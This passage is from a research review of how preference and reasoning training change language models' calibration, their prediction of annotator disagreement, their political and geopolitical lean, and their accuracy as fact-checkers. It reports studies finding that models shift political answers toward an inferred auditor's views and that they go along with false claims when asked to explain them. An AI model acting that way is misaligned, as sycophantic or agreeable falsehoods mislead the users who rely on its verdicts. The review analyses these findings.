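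Other researchers link poor calibration to preference training more directly. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that became overconfident after RLHF or DPO. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, conclude from earlier work that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. They note that OpenAI documented the effect of RLHF in its GPT-4 report but that later releases dropped the practice. They found no calibration results in the published reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. We therefore know little about how well calibrated current assistants are.

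Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a chat model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its internal probabilities. Someone who asks an assistant how sure it is about a verdict sees only the stated confidence, so the errors in the table may overstate the problem for that person.

### What Spectrum Tuning recovers

Sorensen and colleagues tried to repair these losses with a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey or a series of random draws. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. The prompt often doesn't determine the next answer, so the model does best by learning how likely each answer is.

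The researchers used more than 40 sources and kept the test sources separate from the training ones. The retrained models matched the spread of answers better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Their accuracy on steerability was better in 3 of 15 comparisons, the same in 10 and worse in 2. The method therefore mostly preserves what the base model could already do. It also makes the models easier to use, because they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. The drawback is that their general ability stays near the base model's and below the chat model's.

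The researchers also applied the method to the chat models instead of the base models. The average divergence from the target percentages fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same figure as when starting from base models. The test sources were new, so the models can't have learned these populations' answers from the extra training. Ordinary chat training had probably preserved most of the models' knowledge of how people's answers divide but made it harder to elicit.

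Training base models on a tenth of the data did not improve how well they matched the spread of labels. Their average divergence was 0.086, compared with 0.083 without this training, although it helped them produce valid answers.

### Predicting disagreement after RLHF and RLVR

Many current models go through heavy reinforcement learning on problems with a single checkable answer, which might make them worse at anticipating disagreement. Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary RLHF chat models with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. The models in each pair shared a base model, and sizes ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. None of the comparisons included the base model, so they can't show whether RLHF helped or harmed.

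The researchers gave the models the instructions that the human annotators had probably seen and had the models estimate what share of the annotators would apply a label. The labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 randomly sampled items and 200 highly contested ones, on which between a third and a half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority.

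On the contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the split among human labels in only 18% of matched comparisons. The table shows the average error on these items, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Label | RLHF, answers at once | RLHF, reasons first | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reply | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
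| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

On all five labels, the reasoning models did worse than RLHF models that reasoned before answering. They did better than RLHF models that answered immediately on four of the five labels, but when the prompt included worked examples, they did worse than those models on four of the five. Reasoning before answering usually helped the RLHF models, so the reasoning models' weaker results seem to come from how they learned to reason.

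None of the averages is impressive. The researchers had selected items on which people were close to evenly split, so a model that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 17 points. That model would do badly on ordinary items, where people mostly agree.

Results on the random samples were mixed. The reasoning models' percentages were closer to the annotators' in 62% of comparisons, but the models were better at telling which items were contested in only 40%. Ni and colleagues write that the reasoning models had no significant advantage on these samples, although they mark the 62% as statistically significant in their table. A newsroom that checks both easy and difficult claims might therefore see little difference between the two kinds of model unless it looked at the difficult claims separately.

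Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely improved results significantly. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results from another way of using more computing power. In this method, one model scores the reasoning steps in several attempts for correctness, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest total.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 items on which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its RLHF model gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. The reasoning model's approach may be useful for applying PolitiFact's definitions to a claim, but it would be less useful for predicting which claims readers will argue about.

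The researchers cite other work in which the same kind of reasoning *improved* models' calibration about their own answers, and they explain that the two results are compatible. If 60% of annotators choose a label and a model gives it a probability of 100%, the model has no calibration error when the majority label counts as correct, but it fails to predict that 40% of annotators chose differently. A developer could therefore fix a fact-checking model's overconfidence without making it better at predicting disagreement.

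### Correcting a model with a few human judgements

Some of the disagreement between models and people arises because they use the same labels differently. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, correct for this without changing the model. They collect about 100 items labelled by both the model and people, then fit a linear formula that predicts the human label from the model's.

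Suppose a model labels 30 claims "mostly true", but fact-checkers had rated 18 of them "half true", 9 "mostly true" and 3 "false". The method would change all 30 labels to "half true", raising agreement with the fact-checkers from 30% to 60%. But it can't distinguish among those 30 claims. It still gives each one a single label and has no information about how people would split on it.

Across 29 tasks, van den Burg and colleagues report an average relative increase in agreement of 142%, a figure strongly affected by a few tasks with very low initial agreement. On one medical task, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", and the correction raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%, but it made no difference on some other tasks.

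Some of the improvement may come from learning which label is the most common. When three quite different models rated how risky medical questions were, their agreement with the nurse rose from 40%, 43% and 21% to 85% for all three. We would expect this if the correction mostly replaced their answers with the nurse's usual one. The main results don't include a rule that always gives the most common label, which would have shown whether this happened. A correction of this kind could make a model look good at rating news sites if most sites in the sample deserved the same rating.

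In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce the scores of nine individual experts. The experts had rated patent-based business proposals on six criteria, such as whether the technology would work and how innovative the idea was. The researchers mainly used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's internal numbers from a handful of examples. A single example raised exact agreement from 16% to 22% on average, and six examples gave the best result, 25%. The gains depended heavily on which examples they chose.

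The improvement also varied by criterion. The table gives the percentage of scores that exactly matched the expert's, before editing and at the best point afterwards.

| Criterion | Before | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18% | 45% |
| Market size | 20% | 41% |
| Specificity | 30% | 38% |
| Innovativeness | 1% | 7% |
| Need validity | 4% | 9% |
| Competitive advantage | 12% | 13% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models learn a criterion more easily when an expert can judge it from the text of a proposal than when it needs outside knowledge or value judgements. This would suggest that a model could learn to check whether a news site names its owner more easily than to judge whether the site reports responsibly. But the paper weakens the evidence for this distinction by describing market size inconsistently. When it introduces the data, it calls market size a subjective criterion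 that often needs outside knowledge, but when it explains the results, it says experts can often judge market size from the text. The very low scores also need another explanation. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match the experts' scores 10% of the time, so a model that matches them 1% of the time is probably using a different part of the scale, whatever the criterion measures.

When Lin and colleagues added each expert's stated criteria to the background information used for editing, agreement fell for seven of the nine experts. They suggest that experts can't put all of their judgement into words, or that the experts described their standards differently from how they had applied them. Fact-checking organisations have published definitions and editors who enforce them, so their written rules may be more informative than the experts' criteria.

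Experts were also inconsistent over time. When Lin and colleagues asked them to rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, they make the models' results look better, since we can't expect a model to match an expert's old scores much more often than the expert does.

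### Training on the annotators' percentages

In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed what the training rewards. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state a percentage for each label and trained it with GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods that Karouzos and colleagues tested on summaries. They rewarded one version for giving a high percentage to the majority label and another for coming close to the annotators' percentages.

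Their main test, ChaosNLI, has 100 human labels for each item. The task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The table shows agreement with the majority label and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Reward | Agreement with majority | Distance from annotators |
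|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60% | 0.375 |
| Majority label | 70% | 0.477 |
| Annotators' percentages | 74% | 0.192 |
| Annotators' percentages, with more weight on divided items | 77% | 0.181 |

On one of the three main datasets, rewarding the majority label made the model better at picking the most common answer but worse at matching the spread of annotators' answers. Rewarding the percentages improved both. On the other two datasets, which cover emotion, rewarding the majority label also improved both measures. Rewarding the percentages brought the model even closer to the annotators' spread, but made little difference to how often it agreed with the majority.

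The extra weight on divided items probably contributes less to the results than the paper claims. GRPO rescales each item's rewards by how much they vary, so multiplying them all by the same number has almost no effect. The difference between the last two rows may be mostly due to chance.

This experiment trained and tested the model on the same kinds of task, so it shows that direct training works but not that any skill transferred. It also needs several human labels per item, which are expensive. In Ni and colleagues' study, small language models trained on thousands of human labels predicted the annotators' split better than the best large model on most of the datasets. A cheaper option is to put examples of each annotator's past labels in the prompt, predict each annotator's label separately and combine the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports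 competitive results with this method.

### When a fact-checker needs a single verdict

When a record can settle a claim, a fact-checker has no need to reproduce public disagreement about it. If 40% of residents believe something false about the governor's tax cut, that is a reason to publish a full correction. Training a model on the public's percentages would teach it the public's misconceptions, and a model that matched those percentages perfectly would fail any test of accuracy on these questions. Chat training makes models worse at matching the spread of people's answers, but that matters little here as long as the model still gets the verdict right and doesn't overstate its confidence.

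The objection is weaker for the middle of the rating scale, where Chloe Lim found that professional fact-checkers often disagree. If three out of five fact-checkers would call a claim "half true" and two would call it "mostly false", an editor would want to know that before publishing either verdict. The relevant percentages here are the fact-checkers', not the public's. To train or test a model on these percentages, researchers would need many independent professional verdicts on the same claims, which none of these experiments collected.

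The objection doesn't apply to the parts of fact-checking that concern people's reactions. An editor may want to know how listeners understood an ambiguous statement, or which claims are likely to divide readers and should go to a second reviewer. A model that assigns 98% probability to the most common reading would be of little use for either task.

Outlet ratings need both approaches. Whether a site discloses its owner has one right answer, so surveying readers would add nothing. Whether its headlines are deceptive depends partly on how readers interpret them, so the range of interpretations is evidence. How much people trust the site is a separate question, since trust differs by party and a popular site can still publish falsehoods. A model that predicted trust perfectly could still give a very misleading credibility rating.

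## Measurements of political lean in reward models and training stages

Trust in news sites differs by party, as do views on many of the claims that fact-checkers examine. If preference training gives a model a political lean, that lean might affect its verdicts. Most research on the subject measures the opinions that models express, often by asking them to agree or disagree with political statements.

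A political lean in a model's opinions is a good reason to test its fact-checks for bias, but it does not by itself show that they are biased. A model could express support for a higher minimum wage and still report correctly that a particular increase reduced employment. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's expressed preferences from its predictions about economic cause and effect, which users may take as a summary of the evidence.

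### Where chat models and base models land

Chat models usually score left of centre. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

Whether base models also lean left depends on the test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models scored close to zero and most of their chat versions scored to the left, though none near the extreme. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for policy recommendations, which GPT-4o mini then classified. The base models leaned left, but generally less than the chat models.

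In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base version took conservative positions in some completions and liberal ones in others. For example, it predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster but called access to abortion a right. The chat version answered political prompts with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments for and against. Tam suggests that other studies may have found a left lean because their questionnaires force a model to agree or disagree when it would otherwise give both sides.

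A political lean that appears only when a model has to choose an answer may be a poor guide to how assistants usually talk about politics. It could still affect fact-checking verdicts, because a fact-checker's rating scale also forces a choice.

The lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left by default. Their answers moved right when the user was described as a conservative Republican, and this shift was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models that started furthest left moved the most. The paper treats this as a sign of sycophancy, although models that start on the left also have more room to move right. Either way, a test of political bias in fact-checks should vary the apparent politics of the person asking.

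### Reward models and matched political statements

In RLHF, a political lean in the reward model could carry over to the language model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for such a lean using TwinViews-13k, which contains 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one supports less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

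The researchers scored the statements with three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but their training data also differed, so we can't conclude that size caused the difference.

Tone may explain some of the lean. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen, and the other says LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. In another pair, one statement says clean energy will create jobs, and the other criticises subsidies as a waste of taxpayers' money. A reward model that had learned to prefer positive, inclusive language would favour the left-leaning statement in both pairs, whatever it had learned about policy. The clean energy statements also make factual predictions,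 so the scores may partly reflect what the models learned about the evidence.

### Reward models trained only on true and false statements

Ordinary preference data mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. To isolate truthfulness, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They began with base models from the Pythia family, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets:

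- TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions
- SciQ, a collection of science questions
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written.

The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left, and the effect of size is easier to isolate here because every size had the same training data.

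Political content in the data could have caused the lean, so the researchers searched for it using a list of political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. One of the few examples with a possible partisan slant was a question about what was mainly to blame for recent global warming, with human actions as the answer. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 classified 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content. Before training, the researchers removed the political examples they had found, so those examples can't have caused the lean.

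The researchers next tested whether the reward models had picked up clues from wording. If false statements contained words such as "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a model could learn to give right-leaning statements lower scores without learning anything about truth. They trained a much simpler model on each dataset, using only individual words and sequences of two or three words. On the facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it had a similar political lean to the larger models, so wording is a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs. This control would miss subtler features that a language model can detect, such as a calm or scholarly tone.

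The lean varied by topic. In the table below, I added Fulay and colleagues' estimate for each topic to their overall estimate, so a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so they can't be compared.

| Topic | Public reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
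| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The truth-trained models' lean was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that left-leaning statements are more often consistent with the evidence. If that were the cause, we would expect a stronger lean on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong and the parties disagree about it, than on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The explanation may still hold for some topics.

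Fulay and colleagues tested reward models but didn't use them to train a language model. The reward models scored isolated statements of opinion, whereas a fact-check would require them to compare two verdicts on the same claim. A reward model's preference between "mostly true" and "half true" might have little to do with its preference between two opinions.

### Geopolitical preferences before and after chat training

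Some fact-checks concern conflicts between countries, where a model's bias toward certain countries could matter as much as its partisan lean. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of disputes, such as a country shooting down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably.

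Here "bias" means the log-odds of choosing one country over the other, averaged over both orders of the countries. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The researchers also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, since the answer should reverse if the preference is real. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually reversed.

The table shows how far the Chinese developers' models favoured China when the scenarios were in English.

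| Model | Developer | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's country or region. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because seven coin flips would give a result at least this lopsided one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives stronger support (p = 0.032). However, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

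Qwen's shift is hard to explain by facts about China. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, most and "Bretherland", which sounds English, least. Mistral, a French model, favoured Bretherland most. The names give no evidence of who was in the right, so a neutral judge would ignore them. This resembles Nguyen's coin-flip test, in which a chat model leaned towards harmless outcomes without any evidence for them.

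The preference was much weaker, though, when Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. It then chose China and its opponents almost equally often, and its log-odds for China fell to 0.84. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible also roughly halved the preference. A fact-checking system that asks for an explanation before a verdict might therefore show less of this bias, but we can't count on it, because the same change made Gemma and GLM lean further against China.

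Bladon and Bent's evidence doesn't show that humans are the cause, although they blame "the humans" in their paper's title. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, or deliberate choices by developers from side effects of other training. They also can't rule out that the base models had preferences that multiple-choice questions didn't reveal.

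### Repeated answers at each stage of OLMo's training

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the training stages of OLMo 3 7B. The share of prompts with a biased response rose at every stage, from 17.8% for the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR.

"Bias" in this study means repeating the same answer, not leaning politically. The researchers asked the model 30 times to choose a random example of something, such as a popular butterfly. They counted a prompt as biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. After SFT, the model chose the monarch butterfly all 30 times.

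Vo and colleagues then put the same choice into everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the favourite answer usually stayed the same, and shallow if it didn't. During training, deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of prompts, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most of the repetition that training added therefore depended on how the question was asked.

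The result still matters for measurements of political lean, because the same narrowing could make an existing lean look larger. Suppose a base model gives the left-leaning answer to most political questions 60% of the time. Training that only made it give its most common answers more often could raise this to 98%. A test that averages the answers would then show a much stronger lean, even though the most common answers hadn't changed. Researchers can check for this by reporting both the most common answer at each stage and how often the model gives it.

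### Supreme Court cases and the training data

Another approach is to look for a model's opinions in its training text. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight models whether they supported the decisions in 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. They asked about each case 30 times and compared the answers with a survey of the American public. They also searched large collections of training text for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the decision.

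Two versions of an earlier OLMo model tended to support the same decisions as the documents in Dolma, the text collection used to train their base model. The correlation was 0.57 for the version with only SFT and 0.63 for one that also had preference training. Most of the models' answers had no significant correlation with public opinion. These results suggest that pretraining strongly influences a model's positions, although the positions of some models not trained on Dolma also correlated with it.

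Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and the data used in its later training. This is only weak evidence against the idea that preference training introduces a political lean, for three reasons.

The first is a shortage of data. Only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the SFT data, and only 10 had them in the preference data. With 10 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a correlation as strong as the one with Dolma.

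Correlation is also unaffected by shifts that are equal in every case. If preference training made a model 10 points more likely to give the liberal answer in all 32 cases, the cases would keep the same order from least to most liberal, and a correlation based on those liberal shares would not change.

Finally, a reward model can develop a political lean without political training data. Fulay and colleagues removed the political examples they found in their truthfulness data, and the reward models trained on it still leaned left. Searching preference data for documents about abortion or gun control wouldn't reveal this kind of effect.

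### What could be causing the lean

A reward model's political lean may come from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same difference in the base models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data.

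This suggests that the lean Fulay and colleagues found in their truth-trained reward models, which all came from the Pythia family, may have been present in Pythia before any training on truth. It doesn't tell us where a political lean comes from, because love and freedom don't correspond to left and right. One could check by reversing the labels and training Pythia to prefer *false* statements. If the lean comes from an association between truth and left-leaning positions, the reversed models should lean right. If they still lean left, the cause is probably something else, such as the base model.

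To test whether left-leaning statements score higher because they are more often true, researchers could use factual claims with known answers. Half would be convenient for the left and half for the right, with equal numbers of true claims on each side. A reward model that tracks truth would score true claims higher than false ones on both sides. One with a left lean would score the left's false claims higher than the right's. Rewriting each claim in a warm and a critical tone would show how much of the difference comes from style.

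The raters' own politics could also contribute to the lean of ordinary reward models. They can't directly explain the lean of the truth-trained models, because that training didn't use anyone's preferences between chat replies. To measure the raters' influence, a developer could collect judgements on the same replies from Democrats and Republicans, then train two copies of one base model, each on one group's judgements. None of these studies did so.

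Developers' rules for good conduct could also produce an unintended political lean. For example, a rule against demeaning minorities may lead raters to mark down some conservative positions on marriage or immigration. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) claims that aligned models will inevitably lean left. The near-neutral text that Tam got from Llama is some evidence against this, at least when the model can choose how to answer.

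Researchers could test the two versions of OLMo that Nguyen compared on the TwinViews pairs and a set of political fact-checks at every training stage, to see whether opinions and verdicts shift together. Only the version trained on comparisons of chat replies came to favour harmless outcomes. If a political lean also appeared only in that version, this would suggest that the lean comes from conduct data.

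### Training and testing for even-handedness

Developers may be able to reduce a political lean with further training, whatever its cause. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed that a model can treat the two sides differently without stating an opinion. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of harms for Christianity, but declined to make a general attack on Islam and offered a more qualified critique.

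The test has a model write arguments for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. Another language model scores the responses in two ways. "Sentiment consistency" is high when the two sides get similar framing and tone. "Helpfulness consistency", despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the individual responses. The second score is needed because a model could treat both sides equally by refusing everything.

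Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For half of the prompts, the judge compared each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to responses midway between them, as long as they were also helpful. For the other half, it rewarded only helpfulness. As judged by GPT-5.5, sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and helpfulness from 52% to 95%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested, scored 47% and 88%, but it hadn't been trained for this test.

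AI companies have published tests of political lean. Anthropic's test gives the model paired requests from opposing sides of a dispute and checks whether it helps with both or declines both. OpenAI's test looks for five kinds of bias in individual responses but doesn't compare how helpful the model is to each side. Scores that these companies publish for their own models are self-reported, so they should get less weight than results from outsiders.

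Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test themselves. Their model scored 82% before training and 98% after, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90% and Grok 4.3 53%. The 98% is also self-reported, because the researchers were testing their own method, but the test's prompts differed substantially from their training prompts. They also tried the instructions that Anthropic gives Claude to keep it even-handed, which made the tone more consistent but the responses less helpful by about the same amount.

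None of these tests measures whether a verdict is right, and this kind of training could make verdicts worse. A response midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning account may be a reasonable goal for an essay on gun control, but it is a bad goal for a fact-check when one side's claim is false. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only contested differences in framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but their tests on new material measured political bias, not factual accuracy.

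A developer could adapt the method by rewarding a model for giving the same verdict to claims from opposing political sides that have equally strong evidence, such as one governor's claim about a tax cut and another's about the minimum wage. The reward would also have to depend on agreement with fact-checkers, or the model could earn it by calling every claim half true.

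## Tests of finished models as fact-checkers and raters of news outlets

Researchers have also tested finished chat models by asking them to label public claims and rate news websites. They compare the models' answers with the judgements of professional fact-checkers and outlet raters, a standard that none of the experiments on training stages used. These tests measure how well a model performs the tasks, but not whether preference training helped.

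### Agreement with fact-checkers on true and false claims

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims that certified fact-checking organisations had reviewed, and tested whether Google's PaLM 2 models gave the same verdicts. They call this agreement trusted source alignment and distinguish it from truthfulness because even trusted publishers make mistakes.

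About 60% of the claims were rated false and 8% true. The main test left out the other 32%, which had verdicts that fit neither label, such as half-truths and outdated facts. Of the remaining claims, 88% were false, so a model could get 88% right by rejecting every claim. The researchers therefore averaged each model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, so that rejecting every claim would score 50%.

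| PaLM 2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The smallest model rejected nearly everything. The larger ones did better because they accepted more of the true claims.

These results come from a neutral question, "Is it true that...?", and other wordings changed them a lot. When the user mentioned having seen the claim somewhere and asked whether it was likely to be true, the S model accepted only 56% of the true claims. When the user asked it to explain why a claim was true, or to write an article about it, the model accepted nearly all the true claims and over 80% of the false ones.

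Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why the model went along with false claims. Bashlovkina and colleagues repeated the test with false claims about capital cities, using only countries whose capital the model had named correctly. When the user asked for an explanation, the model still went along with 71% of the false claims, including the claim that Munich is the capital of Germany. It may have been following the instruction to explain rather than judging the claim, but the user still ends up with an argument for something false. Any test of a model before and after preference training would need to use the same wording both times, since wording alone can change the results by more than most of the training effects in earlier experiments.

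For claims with in-between verdicts, the researchers let the S model reason step by step and used another copy of the same model to judge whether its answer agreed with the fact-check. The answers were judged to agree 58% of the time. This figure is rough because a model that misinterprets a subtle verdict may also misjudge its own answer.

### PolitiFact's six ratings

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings. The main results cover 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model saw the claim and the name of the person or source behind it, and could answer "not enough information" instead of giving a rating.

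The study's main measure is the F1 score, which combines two percentages for each rating. Precision is how often the model is right when it uses the rating, and recall is how many of the claims that deserve the rating receive it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, one model was right every time it called a claim Pants on Fire, but it found only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way. Its F1 for that rating is therefore 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the average F1 over all six ratings. The last column gives this average after the models received six summaries of PolitiFact articles.

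| Model | Extra ability | Claim only | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Search | web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1 | reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
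| Llama 3.2 90B | none | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Without help, the models did badly. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's exact rating for 27% of the claims. A rule that called every claim "false" would have been right on 31%, although its average F1 would be only 0.08 because it never uses the other five ratings.

These scores are lower than the models would probably get on a simpler task. An answer of "mostly false" counts as entirely wrong when PolitiFact rated the claim "false", and so does an answer that the model lacks information. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another about ratings in the middle of the scale, so no model could be expected to score perfectly. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false.

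Reasoning helped a little in most cases but made Gemini slightly worse. Web search greatly improved GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.32 to 0.27, probably because Gemini, which almost never cited a web page, had trouble finding useful sources. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants' knowledge, but the large gap between GPT-4o's scores with and without search is still informative.

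### Looking up a verdict

Much of the benefit of searching probably came from finding PolitiFact's own answer. GPT-4o Search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. When Bashlovkina and colleagues gave PaLM 2 only search results from before the fact-check was published, its average accuracy rose only from 72% to 74%. The two studies used different models and very different search methods, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, GPT-4o Search would probably do worse on claims that no fact-checker has reviewed.

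The summaries gave the models the answer even more directly. Each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries included the one about the claim being tested. The models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. That may be true, but this test can't establish it, because a model that can copy a verdict doesn't need to reason from the evidence. A better test would have used summaries that gave the evidence but no verdict or conclusion.

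Even so, the models matched only about a quarter of PolitiFact's verdicts without help, which suggests that they had not memorised many of them, although the verdicts had been on the web for years before developers trained the models. An archive of some 25,000 verdicts, most of them on obscure claims, is apparently hard to memorise. Memorisation is a more serious concern with ratings of well-known news outlets, because there are far fewer of them and other websites repeat them often.

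DeVerna and colleagues also examined the sources that the GPT search models cited. Most had high NewsGuard scores and leaned left. A site counted as left-leaning if Democrats shared links to it on Twitter more than Republicans did, so the label describes the site's audience rather than its content. PolitiFact itself leans left by this measure, so a model that looked up PolitiFact's verdict on every claim would appear biased. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, so PolitiFact alone does not explain it. One possibility they mention is that accuracy and political lean are correlated among the sources available online.

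### Rating outlets from a homepage or a web address

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but some also rated many reliable sites unreliable. GPT-4o mini did this with 32% of the reliable sites, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 35%. NewsGuard's criteria include corrections and ownership, which a homepage may not reveal, so missing information could explain some of the errors.

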